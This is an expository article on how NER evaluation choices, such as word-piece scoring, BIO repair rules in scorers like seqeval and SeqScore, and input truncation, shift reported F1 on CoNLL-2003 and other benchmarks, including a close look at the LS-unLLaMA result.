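The best way to score also depends on the intended use. If a program hides the names in a document before publication, hiding two words of a three-word name is better than hiding none, so the share of name words it finds is more informative than the share of names it finds with perfect boundaries. If a program collects names for a database, "York City" is a wrong entry, so exact matching is the better test.

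Dukić similarly considers token-level scores suitable when small boundary errors are acceptable, but warns that they can overestimate a model's ability. He uses exact spans throughout his thesis because none of its tasks needs such leniency. Any word-level score should leave out correct O labels.

### Which word pieces count

"Token-level" can also refer to units smaller than words. For the organisers of CoNLL-2003, a token was a word or a punctuation mark, but for BERT it is a word piece. Younes gives the example of the first name "Nadim", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "Na", "##di" and "##m". A researcher can score such a name in several ways:

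- use only the prediction on the first piece;
- copy the reference label to all the pieces and score every prediction;
- let the pieces vote on a label for the word.

Scoring every piece separately gives more weight to words that the tokenizer splits. Suppose a text has two one-word names, one with a single piece and the other with five, and a system finds one of them and marks nothing else. Its word-level recall is 1/2 whichever name it finds. Its piece-level recall is 1/6 if it finds the short name and 5/6 if it finds the long one. Precision is 1 in each case, so F1 is 0.67 for words and either 0.29 or 0.91 for pieces.

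The number of pieces in a name depends on the tokenizer, not on the name's importance, so two models with different tokenizers will have different numbers of reference labels for the same test set. SciBERT's vocabulary, for example, shares only 42% of its entries with BERT's. Beltagy and colleagues don't specify whether the tokens in their PICO score are words or pieces. If they were pieces, the two models would have been tested on different sets of units.

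Scoring characters avoids this problem, since the characters are the same for every model. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean benchmarks, reports both character-level F1 and F1 over whole names. The character score leaves out the O label and gives partial credit when a prediction overlaps a name. It still gives long names more weight than short ones, but the weights don't depend on the tokenizer.

A vote also returns one label per word, but it needs its own rules. If the first piece of a long name has the label B and the others have I, a simple majority would choose I and lose the label that marks the start of the name. The program therefore has to take the vote on the entity type alone and restore B or I afterwards. Words with two pieces also need a rule for ties. The table shows how four predictions for a five-piece person name (PER) would fare, with the B and I labels left out.

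| Predicted types of the five pieces | First piece | Vote | All pieces as one exact span | Pieces correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER, PER, PER, PER, PER | Correct | Correct | Correct | 5 of 5 |
| PER, PER, O, PER, PER | Correct | Correct | Wrong | 4 of 5 |
| O, PER, PER, PER, PER | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 4 of 5 |
| PER, O, O, O, O | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 5 |

The fourth column shows why scoring all pieces can be harsher when spans must match exactly. One wrong piece makes the whole name count as wrong, even though the model may have labeled the word well enough for practical use. A model that labels each piece correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five pieces right only about 90% of the time. Errors on pieces of the same word are probably not independent, so the real penalty should be smaller.

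If only a B tag can open a span, exact-match F1 over all word pieces is never higher than F1 over first pieces for the same predictions. The number of reference spans is the same under both methods. Scoring all pieces cannot add true positives, because a name predicted correctly on all its pieces is also correct on the first piece of each word. It also cannot reduce the number of predicted spans, because each B on a first piece opens a span under both methods, and a B on a later piece opens an additional one. There are occasional exceptions when a scorer lets a stray I open a span.

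### First-piece scoring in practice

Dukić scores only the first piece of each word. Younes does the same by default and also excludes the other pieces from training. The software in *DeformAr* can also use the last piece or all pieces, but Younes chose the first because labeling every piece can distort how often each label occurs. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), which tests a multilingual version of BERT on NER in five languages, also discards the predictions on later pieces before computing F1 over names.

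The code in Hugging Face's course instead copies each word's label to all its pieces, changing B to I on the later ones. Before scoring, it removes only the positions labelled "ignore", which are the markers at the start and end of the sentence and any padding. The scorer therefore receives ten labels for the sentence about British lamb instead of nine, and it compares spans of word pieces. This doesn't change F1 for that sentence because none of its names is split, but it can when a name is split, as "Nadim" is.

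The course then suggests an exercise in which readers label only the first piece of each word and mark the others "ignore", to keep words with many pieces from having too much influence on training. But the scoring code removes every ignored position, so this change also restricts scoring to first pieces. The program still calls the result F1, so two people who follow the same lesson can report F1 scores with different definitions, even if neither changes the scoring code.

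In *Calculate F1 score in a NER task with BERT*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asks how to merge word pieces into words before computing F1 over names. The answer recommends seqeval, which "will do all of this for you", along with an example script. But seqeval receives only lists of labels and has no information about which pieces belong to the same word. The code that prepares those lists has to do the merging, so a paper that cites seqeval may report scores for either words or pieces.

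Published measurements of this choice's effect are hard to find. None of the three sources, Dukić, Younes and Hugging Face's course, scores the same predictions both on first pieces only and on all pieces. Experiments that compare training on first pieces with training on all pieces don't isolate the effect of scoring, because they change the model and therefore its predictions. Unless both models were scored in the same way, such a comparison could not show how much of a difference in F1 came from the scoring. A model trained only on first pieces has also had no direct training in labeling the later ones, so scoring all its pieces would penalize it for predictions that its developers meant to discard.

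On the CoNLL-2003 test set, scoring every word piece instead of only the first piece of each word would lower F1 by about one point if roughly 56 names were right on their first pieces but had an error on a later one. Whether a model makes that many such errors depends on its tokenizer and training. Anyone with the model's raw predictions could check by scoring them both ways.

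## Two scorers and one set of predictions on CoNLL-2003

In *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, Lignos and Kamyab (2020) scored the same predictions with different treatments of label sequences that break the BIO rules. They did this after failing to replicate results from NCRF++, a popular sequence-labeling toolkit whose developers had won a "most reproducible" paper award in 2018.

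One of the two researchers was rewriting NCRF++'s models as a learning exercise. The rewritten models matched the toolkit's F1 when their last layer was a conditional random field (CRF), which scores the labels of a sentence together. They scored lower than the toolkit when the last layer was a softmax, which picks the most probable label for each word separately. The other researcher had written a separate version and found the same pattern, as did two other projects in their lab. The two researchers' versions shared only an external scorer. NCRF++'s own scorer gave softmax models higher scores than other scorers did.

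### Why models produce improper label sequences

Lignos and Kamyab define an improper label sequence as one that the labeling scheme does not allow. In BIO, this happens only when an I label starts a sentence, follows an O, or follows a B or I of a different type.

Their example of how this happens is the name "Charity Jones". Suppose a model has often seen "Pat Jones" in training, where "Jones" has the label I-PER, but has never seen "Charity" as a name. It might assign these (invented) probabilities:

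| Word | O | B-PER | I-PER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Jones | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A softmax model picks the tag with the highest number in each row, which gives O, I-PER. Each tag is reasonable for its word, but I-PER continues a person's name, and the O before it means that no name has started.

Many NER systems, including half of those that Lignos and Kamyab trained, use a richer scheme called BIOES, which adds E for the last word of a multi-word name and S for a one-word name. BIOES has more rules, so a model can break them in more ways, and it is often unclear how to read the resulting tag sequence. For example, Lignos and Kamyab conclude that there is no single answer to how many names a scorer should find in B-PER, E-PER, E-PER.

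### Three scores for one sequence

*SeqScore* (Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos, 2021) illustrates the possible treatments with a fragment of the CoNLL-2003 training data. Two of the predicted labels are wrong, those for "Liberal" and "Duma", which should both be B.

| Word | his | Liberal | Democratic | party | and | the | Russian | Duma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | O | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | B-MISC | B-ORG |
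| Predicted | O | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | B-MISC | I-ORG |

The scorer *conlleval* treats a stray I tag as a B and starts a new span there. It marks an organisation from "Liberal" to "party" and a miscellaneous name at "Russian". The type changes at "Duma", so it starts another organisation there. All three spans match the reference, so F1 is 1.00. Palen-Michel and colleagues call this treatment "begin" repair.

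Under "discard" repair, only a B can open a span. The scorer skips "Liberal Democratic party" because no B opens it, finds "Russian", and skips "Duma". The only predicted span is correct and the reference has three, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.50. NCRF++ seems to follow this rule. Lignos and Kamyab found its code hard to understand, but concluded that it opens a name only at a B, or also at an S in BIOES.

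Stanza, another NLP toolkit, also skips "Liberal Democratic party", but when the type changes within a name, it keeps all the words as one span and uses the type of the last word. It therefore treats "Russian Duma" as a single organisation, which matches nothing in the reference, so F1 is 0.

None of these rules is the correct one. The CoNLL-2000 organisers proposed the begin rule to resolve inconsistent labels. It also suits the original CoNLL-2003 files, where an I at the start of a name is normal, because it lets one script read both labeling schemes.

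Begin repair does well on this fragment because the model labeled the right words with the right types. It does worse on "Charity Jones visited Paris" with the predicted labels O, I-PER, O, B-LOC. It turns "Jones" into a one-word name, which is a false positive, and the full name is still a false negative. With "Paris" correct, F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50. Discarding the stray label leaves the false negative as the only error, and F1 rises to 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67.

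### The gap on CoNLL-2003

To find out which case is more common, Lignos and Kamyab trained softmax models with NCRF++ on the English CoNLL-2003 data and scored each model's output with both the toolkit's scorer and seqeval. They had checked that seqeval gives the same results as conlleval on BIO labels. The models were LSTMs, a type of neural network that was standard for NER before BERT. Some also processed each word's letters with a second LSTM or a convolutional network (CNN). Three architectures, two labeling schemes and ten random starting points per combination gave 60 runs.

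| Labels | Letters read by | NCRF++ scorer | seqeval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOES | nothing | 88.78 | 88.21 | 0.57 |
| BIOES | LSTM | 90.76 | 90.20 | 0.56 |
| BIOES | CNN | 90.62 | 89.99 | 0.63 |
| BIO | nothing | 88.41 | 87.98 | 0.43 |
| BIO | LSTM | 90.49 | 89.93 | 0.56 |
| BIO | CNN | 90.46 | 89.88 | 0.58 |

These are mean F1 scores on the test set. The toolkit's developers had published 90.77 for the BIOES model with the LSTM, and the replication reached 90.76 with their scorer but only 90.20 with seqeval. Someone who used seqeval, the standard scorer, would have concluded that the replication failed. The 0.56-point gap between the scorers is about four times the difference between the LSTM and the CNN in the BIOES rows, which is the kind of difference such experiments are meant to measure.

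Over the 30 runs for each scheme, the mean gap on the test set was 0.58 points for BIOES and 0.52 for BIO. On the development set, it was 0.53 and 0.40. The 95% confidence intervals extend no more than 0.05 points from these means. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the two scores of each run gave p < 0.0001 in all four cases.

For each run, Lignos and Kamyab used the checkpoint with the highest development score from NCRF++'s own scorer. This choice could have favored that scorer slightly, but it can't explain the direction of the gap. They also scored the development set after every pass through the training data, 6,000 times in all, and NCRF++'s scorer gave the higher F1 every time. Early in training the gap was several points, presumably because the models had not yet learned the labeling rules.

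### When discarding raises F1

A short calculation shows why discarding almost always wins. Let P be the number of predicted spans under begin repair and R the number of reference spans. If the scorer discards k spans, c of which were correct, F1 changes from

2TP / (P + R) to 2(TP − c) / (P + R − k).

Discarding the repaired spans raises F1 whenever c / k is less than half the original F1. For a system with an F1 of 0.90, that means F1 rises if fewer than 45% of the repaired spans are correct. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, discarding about 62 spans that are all wrong would raise such a system's F1 by half a point.

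In practice the share of correct spans is far below 45%. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Conditional Random Fields for Sequence Labeling*, counted the spans that begin repair creates in the output of a BERT model with a CRF. On the CoNLL-2003 development set, begin repair created 76 spans, and two were correct. These 76 spans made up 1.3% of the model's predicted spans but 12% of its false positives. Discarding them would raise precision from 89.4% to 90.6% but lose two correct names. Across the eight datasets, the highest share of correct spans was about 26%, for a task that divides sentences into phrases.

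A stray I is often a sign that the model was unsure about the name, so the repaired span is usually wrong. Discarding such spans is a sensible way to clean up a system's output, but when one paper does this and another doesn't, the resulting difference in scores looks like a difference between models.

### SeqScore's experiments

Palen-Michel and colleagues developed SeqScore, a scorer that lets users choose begin or discard repair for improper BIO label sequences and save the repaired labels to a file. If users choose neither, the program stops with an error when a sequence is improper. Lignos, Kruse and Rueda (2023), in *Improving NER Research Workflows with SeqScore*, acknowledge that this frustrates some users but prefer it to a silent default that could affect results.

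The 2021 experiments used MasakhaNER, a collection of NER datasets in ten African languages, and two multilingual language models, XLM-R and multilingual BERT (mBERT). The team trained each model ten times per language but left out mBERT on Amharic because mBERT had not been trained on the script. Discard repair gave the higher mean F1 in all 19 comparisons. The gain averaged 0.61 points and ranged from 0.30 for XLM-R on Luganda to 1.27 for mBERT on Kinyarwanda.

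Only four of the 19 gains were statistically significant, but this understates how consistent the effect is. Palen-Michel and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which treats the two sets of ten scores as unrelated samples, even though the scores came in pairs from the same outputs. Lignos and Kamyab's test used this pairing. The rank-sum test shows whether the gain is large relative to the variation between training runs, and in most languages it isn't.

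The team also looked at individual errors in two of the XLM-R outputs. In Wolof, begin repair produced the right name in 3 of 13 cases and discarding was right in 2. Discarding still gives the better F1, because begin repair was right only 23% of the time and would need to be right about 32% of the time to break even for a system with an F1 near 65. In Nigerian Pidgin, begin repair was right in 1 of 12 cases and discarding in 4.

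In practice, researchers are more likely to compare two models that different teams scored with different rules. The table shows XLM-R's lead over mBERT for each combination of rules, calculated from the mean scores.

| XLM-R scored with | mBERT scored with | Lead on Kinyarwanda | Lead on Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin | Begin | 1.15 | −0.08 |
| Discard | Discard | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| Discard | Begin | 2.37 | 0.51 |
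| Begin | Discard | −0.12 | −0.58 |

With the same rule for both models, XLM-R is about a point better on Kinyarwanda, and the two are level on Nigerian Pidgin. Using a different rule for each model can double XLM-R's lead on Kinyarwanda or erase it. On Nigerian Pidgin, it can make either model look half a point better, and mBERT's apparent lead of 0.58 points is statistically significant (p = 0.045). In seven of the nine languages, whether the difference between the models is significant depends on which rule each team used.

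Split sentences in the data may have affected these results. Lignos and colleagues later found that MasakhaNER's creators had split long sentences to fit their models' length limits, sometimes in the middle of a name. The second half of such a name begins with an I label in the reference itself. Discard repair would remove that half from the reference unless someone had corrected it first, and a model trained on such sentences could learn to start sentences with an I label. The 2021 paper doesn't specify which version of the data it used.

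A few other reference datasets also contain improper sequences, with three in the Spanish CoNLL-2002 data and ten in the original German CoNLL-2003 data. Palen-Michel and colleagues found none in the English CoNLL-2003 data, so the half-point gap there comes entirely from the models' predictions.

### Default and strict mode in seqeval

Nakayama's seqeval can apply either rule. In the documentation's example, the reference labels for three words are B-NP, I-NP, O, where NP stands for noun phrase, and the predicted labels are I-NP, I-NP, O. Default mode treats the first I as the start of a span, as conlleval does, so the predicted span covers the same two words as the reference and F1 is 1.00. In strict mode, the user also names the labeling scheme. Under the BIO scheme (IOB2 in seqeval), the prediction contains no valid span, so F1 is 0.00.

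Strict mode usually gives the higher score on real output, even though its name and the example make it look harsher. This is because the spans it rejects are mostly wrong. Palen-Michel and colleagues equate it with discard repair, the rule that scored highest in all their comparisons.

In 2020, Lignos and Kamyab recommended seqeval as the best scorer available, partly because it copied conlleval's rule faithfully. seqeval added its strict mode around the time SeqScore was developed. A later paper that cites seqeval without naming the mode probably used the default. Hugging Face's seqeval wrapper, for example, leaves both the mode and the scheme unset unless the user specifies them.

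Other software makes the choice for the user. The text-processing toolkit medkit calls seqeval in strict mode for BILOU labels (a variant of BIOES) and in default mode for BIO labels. A user who compares the two labeling schemes with medkit would also change the repair rule, and could mistake the rule's effect for an advantage of BILOU.

### Half a point among the top scores

The two highest CoNLL-2003 results that Dukić and Šnajder list, 0.946 and 0.941, are also half a point apart. Differences within a single paper can be far smaller. In *Diffusion-MF*, Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh (2026) report scores between 92.43 and 92.51 for three variants of a new model built on BERT, and they advise caution about such small differences.

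It is less clear whether the choice of scorer has changed the order of the top systems. Lignos and Kamyab considered this unlikely because the best systems generally did not use softmax output. A year later, Palen-Michel and colleagues described large language models as particularly prone to improper sequences, and took their examples from BERT's output on CoNLL-2003.

A more accurate system has fewer false positives to discard. A system with an F1 of 0.94 that predicts about as many names as the reference contains has roughly 340 false positives on the test set. About 60 of them would have to come from stray labels for the choice of rule to change F1 by half a point. If 12% did, as in the BERT output that Wei and colleagues examined, that would be about 40 false positives, and the choice would change F1 by a third of a point. That is enough to matter for a narrow lead, but too little to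 explain the 0.9-point gap between 0.941 and 0.932.

Readers usually can't check, because papers leave out the necessary details. Palen-Michel and colleagues examined twelve papers with leading CoNLL-2003 results against three of their five reporting guidelines, which are to name the labeling scheme, name an external scorer, and state the repair rule. Two papers named their scorer. One of these met all three guidelines, and the other left out only the labeling scheme. A third paper gave only the labeling scheme. The original BERT paper was among those that met none of the three explicitly.

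The other ten scores may still be correct, and some of the systems may never produce an improper sequence. But a reader would need the code or the raw predictions to find out, and many of the code releases the team looked at contained no evaluation code.

### Models that avoid the problem

The choice of repair rule doesn't matter if a model can only produce valid label sequences. One way to ensure this is constrained decoding, which gives every forbidden pair of neighboring labels a very low score and then searches for the whole sequence with the best score. Lester, Pressel and colleagues (2020) tested this method on CoNLL-2003 in *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers*.

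For "Charity Jones", this rules out O, I-PER. Of the remaining sequences, B-PER, I-PER has a probability of 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, and O, B-PER has 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. The program chooses the first and finds the full name, which neither begin nor discard repair could have done. But if the model had given "Charity" a probability of 0.80 for O and 0.10 for B-PER, the most probable valid sequence would be O, B-PER, which produces the same false positive as begin repair.

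Over ten runs on CoNLL-2003, models with constrained decoding averaged 91.44, and models with a CRF averaged 91.61. The difference was not significant, and the constrained models trained in about half the time. On OntoNotes, a larger dataset with 18 types of name, the constrained models scored 1.3 points lower than the CRF models, so constraints don't replace everything a CRF learns.

An ordinary CRF makes improper sequences rarer but doesn't forbid them. When Lignos and Kamyab repeated their experiments with CRF models, the average gap between the two scorers was at most 0.015 points. Wei and colleagues found larger gaps with BERT. Their results for CoNLL-2003 appear to be the best of ten runs:

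| Model | Begin | Discard |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without a CRF | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| BERT with a CRF | 90.4 | 90.6 |

On four Chinese NER datasets, discarding raised the average F1 of the CRF model by 1.2 to 1.8 points. A CRF learns from the training data that an I-LOC rarely follows an O, but other evidence can outweigh this. Wei and colleagues imagine a model that has seen "America" only in "North America", where it is always labeled I-LOC. In "Nathan left America last month", the model may label "America" I-LOC again, even though the word before it is labeled O. The length of training may also matter, since Lester and colleagues note that a CRF doesn't always learn the rules about neighboring labels early on, and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned BERT only briefly.

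The table also shows how an unstated repair rule could affect a design decision. With the same rule for both models, the CRF adds 0.2 or 0.3 points. If one team scores BERT without a CRF using discard repair, and another scores BERT with a CRF using begin repair, both get 90.4 and the CRF appears to add nothing. Wei and colleagues address the problem by forbidding improper sequences during both training and decoding, which brought the score to 91.7. Forbidding them only during decoding gave 91.2.

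Span-based models avoid the issue because they predict a start, an end and a type for each name, so there are no labels to repair. Generative models that list names as text don't produce stray I labels either, but their output needs other rules, such as one for matching a name to the input.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Younes still listed undocumented scorer behavior among the reasons why NER results are hard to reproduce. Some papers do document it. Dukić and Šnajder specified seqeval's strict mode in 2024, as did Sarkar and colleagues for their Sanskrit benchmark in 2026. Floquet and colleagues state that they keep complete spans and ignore malformed fragments. Their scheme is equivalent to BIOES, so a name that begins properly but lacks an end label is malformed. If a model labels "John Jr." as the beginning and middle of a person's name and the next word as O, the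 name doesn't count, but the corresponding BIO labels would be valid and the name would count as correct.

*CardioLM* (2026), which presents language models for cardiology, compares names by type and exact character positions, and reports both micro and macro averages. The scorer has nothing to repair when it receives character positions. If a model outputs BIO labels, though, the program that converts them to positions still needs a repair rule.

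*Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) is a less clear case. It uses seqeval with what it calls the lenient scoring function, so that "the World Health Organization" receives partial credit when the reference leaves out "the". But seqeval's default mode is lenient only about improper tag sequences and gives no credit for a span with the wrong boundary. The paper's description therefore fits a word-level score better than the span F1 that seqeval reports, and readers can't tell which of the two the results are.

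## The LS-unLLaMA result and inputs cut at 64 tokens

Some names are never scored because the software cuts off part of a long input before passing it to the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning*, reported an F1 of 93.19 on CoNLL-2003 and called it state of the art. Their paper gives the learning rate, batch size and other training settings, but not the maximum input length. Dukić and Šnajder inspected the code and found that it cut every input after 64 tokens.

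LS-unLLaMA, the model behind the score, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Llama 2 generates text one token at a time, and a "causal mask" prevents each token from using information from the tokens after it. The mask is a handicap in NER because the words after a name often reveal its type. Li and colleagues added a layer that predicts a label for each token and trained the model on labeled sentences. It scored 74.76 with the mask and 93.19 without it.

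The lead over other systems was much smaller. The best competitor in Li and colleagues' table, InstructUIE, generates its answers as text and scored 92.94. The 0.25-point gap is about 14 names. The table leaves out scores of 94.6 and 94.1 that others had already published, so Dukić and Šnajder call 93.19 competitive but not state of the art.

### Why memory depends on input length

A language model compares every token in an input with every other token and stores the results in an attention matrix. An input of n tokens needs n × n entries, so 64 tokens need 4,096 entries, 128 need 16,384, and 256 need 65,536. Llama 2 has 32 of these matrices in each of its 32 layers. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) give a model several copies of a sentence in a row, so that the later copies can draw on the whole sentence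 without any change to the attention mask. With five copies, the matrix is 25 times as large.

Training also requires memory for intermediate results, which the program must keep for every token in every layer to work out how to adjust the model. For short inputs, this memory grows roughly in proportion to length. The number of attention entries per token rises with length, but at 64 tokens it is only 32 × 64 = 2,048 per layer, while each token has several other intermediate results of 4,096 numbers each.

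Li and colleagues trained on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The example code in the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *LS-LLaMA*, loads the model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. At that precision, seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, leaving about 10 for everything else.

A few long sentences can use up that space, because the program pads all sentences in a batch to the same length. If one sentence in a batch of eight has 100 tokens and the other seven have 20 each, the batch contains 240 real tokens but takes up 800 positions. A limit of 64 tokens per sentence reduces the total to 512 positions. The limit matters most for the batch with the longest sentence, even if nearly all sentences are short.

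There are other ways to save memory. Dukić and Šnajder stored the parameters as 4-bit numbers, which reduces their size from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them. This let them train on batches of 16 sentences with a limit of 128 tokens on a 40-gigabyte card. Kukić and colleagues processed eight sentences at a time and updated the model after every fourth batch, which has much the same effect as a batch of 32.

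Saving memory during training is also no reason to cut the test sentences. Testing needs less memory because the program doesn't have to keep intermediate results for updating the model, and it can process one sentence at a time. But scripts usually prepare the training and test data with the same function, so a limit chosen for training also applies to the test data.

### What the cut removes

The 64-token limit counts word pieces rather than whole words. Sentences in the CoNLL-2003 test set average 13.4 words. Even if the tokenizer split every word in two, 64 tokens would hold about 31 words, so most sentences should fit. Sentences with many names reach the limit after fewer words, however, because tokenizers tend to split names. Two models with the same limit but different tokenizers can also cut the same sentence at different words.

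Neither Li and colleagues nor Dukić and Šnajder report how many test sentences have more than 64 tokens, or how many names lie beyond the cut. Counting them requires only the dataset and the tokenizer.

At test time, the model can't find names in the part of a sentence that was cut off. Truncation also removes names from the training data, but this probably matters less, because the training set has more than 14,000 sentences and most of their names come before the cut. However, if long sentences are mostly of one kind, such as lists of results, the model is trained on fewer examples of the names that appear late in them.

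The cut can also affect names that remain in the input. Suppose the 64th token is "Jordan" and the next words are "told reporters". Without those words, the model has less evidence that Jordan is a person and not the country. This loss affects LS-unLLaMA but not the version with the causal mask, which couldn't have used the later words anyway. Dukić and Šnajder found that 59% of the grammatical links for words in names in the CoNLL-2003 training data are to words on their right, which helps explain why removing the mask raises scores so much.

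Finally, the cut can fall inside a name. If "World Health" is just before the limit and "Organization" just after it, a program that cuts the labels along with the text shortens the reference label to "World Health". A model that marks those two words then gets full credit, although the annotators marked all three.

### Two ways to score a lost tail

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reference spans, and 50 of them lie beyond the cut. The system predicts 950 spans in the remaining text and gets 874 right. The scorer can either drop the 50 spans from the reference or keep them and count them as missed.

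| Treatment of the tail | Predicted | Correct | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 950 | 874 | 950 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Counted as missed | 950 | 874 | 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.874 | 0.896 |

The predictions are identical, but F1 differs by 2.4 points. All of the difference comes from recall, because the system makes no predictions in the tail that could be wrong. More generally, let t be the share of reference spans beyond the cut. If the system predicts as many spans as remain in the reference, then

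F1 with the tail missed = F1 with the tail dropped × (1 − t) / (1 − t/2).

When t is small, each percent of names beyond the cut lowers F1 by about half a percent. On CoNLL-2003, about 60 such names would lower a score of 93.19 by half a point. If the published score leaves out names beyond the cut, about 30 of them would erase LS-unLLaMA's lead over InstructUIE.

Neither treatment gives the score the system would have had on complete inputs. If it had predicted 50 spans in the tail and got 40 right, its F1 would have been 2 × 914 / 2,000 = 0.914. In this case, dropping the tail gives too high a score, because the tail is harder than the rest, and counting it as missed gives too low a score.

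Counting annotations in the truncated tail as missed is still the better rule for comparing published systems. It scores every system against the same reference annotations and treats the length limit as a limitation of the system. If the scorer drops the tail, a system with a shorter limit is evaluated on a smaller and possibly easier test set.

The treatment of the tail affects macro F1 even more if some types occur only late in a text. A user describes training data of this kind in *Fine tuning token classifier with very long sequences*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, and insists that the inputs must not be truncated. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.90 on each of two types, and a third type occurs only beyond the cut. Counting the tail as missed gives a macro F1 of 0.60. Dropping the tail removes the third type from the test, so the macro F1 over the remaining types is 0.90.

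### What common training scripts do

Hugging Face's example scripts don't score words beyond the length limit. The documented command for training on CoNLL-2003 sets that limit to 128 tokens. The script tokenizes each sentence, cuts it to the limit, and then looks up the reference label for each remaining token, so seqeval never receives the labels of the words that were cut. Hugging Face's *LLM Course* aligns labels with tokens in the same way, but uses the model's own maximum length as the limit.

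The results show no sign of this problem. The scorer would stop with an error if it received more reference labels than predictions, but the script has already cut both lists to the same length. To count entities past the cutoff as missed, a researcher has to keep the original labels and fill in O for every word without a prediction.

Other software also treats the limit as a detail of data preparation. A data loader on DagsHub for BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, includes the maximum length in the name of the prepared data file. This keeps data prepared with different limits separate on the researcher's computer, but it doesn't put the limit in the paper.

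The limit may be a software default that the researcher did not choose. LLaMA-Factory, a package for fine-tuning language models, does not replace its defaults with a model's own settings, so users who want a different maximum input length have to set it themselves (GitHub discussion, 2024). In another GitHub exchange, a user asked why the training code for Alpaca, an early model based on LLaMA, had a default of 512 tokens when LLaMA accepts 2,048.

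It isn't clear from the LS-unLLaMA documentation how tokens past the cutoff were scored. The training command in the README specifies only a script, a dataset and a model size, so anyone who runs it uses whatever length limit is in the script and may not know there is one. The training command in the PyPI documentation for BiLLM, a toolkit the team released later, has no length setting either.

The model card for a Llama 2 model trained with BiLLM, WhereIsAI's *billm-llama-7b-conll03-ner*, is more detailed. It gives an F1 of 0.9319, the same as in the paper, along with the random seed, the optimizer and the results after each of ten epochs. Hugging Face's training program generated the card, but scripts normally tokenize and cut the text before passing it to this program, so the card doesn't list the length limit. Automatic documentation can therefore omit a length limit even when it includes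 much less important details.

The card's scores, with recall at 93.95 and precision at 92.43, are weak evidence that the script leaves the cut-off tail out of scoring. Counting a large tail as missed would lower recall without affecting precision, so recall would probably be the lower of the two. A Mistral model from the same toolkit, WhereIsAI's *billm-mistral-7b-conll03-ner*, shows the same pattern, with recall at 93.93 and precision at 92.73. The scores would also fit a test set with very few long sentences, or a newer script with a higher limit.

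If the original script aligns labels as Hugging Face's examples do, the 93.19 score covers only the part of the test set that fits into 64 tokens. In *LS-BiLLMs*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply LS-unLLaMA's method to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and again report gains over encoder models like BERT.

Dukić and Šnajder complain about three unreported evaluation details: the type of average, the unit scored and the word pieces counted. They don't include maximum length, although it is the only undocumented setting they traced to a particular score. They report their own limit and say it shortened fewer than ten sentences in each part of each dataset. They don't specify how they scored those sentences, but this can't matter much. The test set has about one name per eight words. If nine sentences each lost 20 words, they would lose about 22 names, and counting these as missed would lower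 F1 by about 0.2 points.

### Whether the cut changed the score

Dukić and Šnajder compare the 64-token limit with their own limit of 128 and write that such decisions have "a significant impact on overall performance". They didn't train the same model with both limits, so they didn't measure this impact. Comparing their results with those of the other two papers doesn't support their claim either.

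| Model | Li and colleagues, 64 tokens | Dukić and Šnajder, 128 tokens | Kukić and colleagues, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with causal mask | 74.76 | 74.4 | – |
| Llama 2 7B without mask | 93.19 | 90.8 | – |
| Mistral 7B with causal mask | – | 75.6 | 77.88 |
| Mistral 7B without mask | – | 92.7 | 93.69 |
| RoBERTa-base | 92.13 | 88.3 | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.59 | 90.0 | 92.64 |

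RoBERTa is a widely used encoder similar to BERT. Li and colleagues may have used a different token limit for it, since their paper doesn't state one.

The middle column has the lowest score in every row where it can be compared with another, whereas scores should rise from left to right if a longer limit improved them. Without the mask, Llama 2 scored 2.4 points lower with 128 tokens than LS-unLLaMA did with 64. Dukić and Šnajder's best version, which removes the mask from only the middle half of the layers, scored 92.0, which is 1.2 points below LS-unLLaMA.

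The RoBERTa-large results show that settings other than the input limit can produce gaps of this size. A later paper from the same research group, by Kukić and colleagues including Dukić and Šnajder, uses a limit of 256 tokens, which is longer than any sentence in its datasets. RoBERTa-large scored 2.6 points higher there than in the group's earlier result, but the old limit of 128 had cut fewer than ten test sentences. Even if the earlier score counted names in the cut text as missed, those sentences would need about 310 names after their 128th token, more than 30 each, to explain the gain, so nearly all of it must have come from something else.

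All three teams used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. The rank sets the size of the adapters, and a scaling parameter sets how strongly they affect the model.

| Setting | Li and colleagues | Dukić and Šnajder | Kukić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of stored parameters | 16-bit in the README | 4-bit | 4-bit |
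| Adapter rank | 12 | 64 | 16 |
| Scaling parameter | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.00008 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Sentences per batch | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Batches per update | not stated | 4 | 4 |
| Epochs | 10 in the training curves | 5 | 10 |
| Model tested | not stated | last | best on validation data |
| Runs averaged | not stated | 5 | 5 |

Standard LoRA multiplies the adapters' output by the scaling parameter divided by the rank. This factor is 2.67 for Li and colleagues, 0.25 for Dukić and Šnajder, and 1 for Kukić and colleagues. The lowest scores occur with the smallest factor and the shortest training. This doesn't prove that either caused the low scores, but both are at least as plausible as the length limit, and they apply to every sentence rather than only the longest ones.

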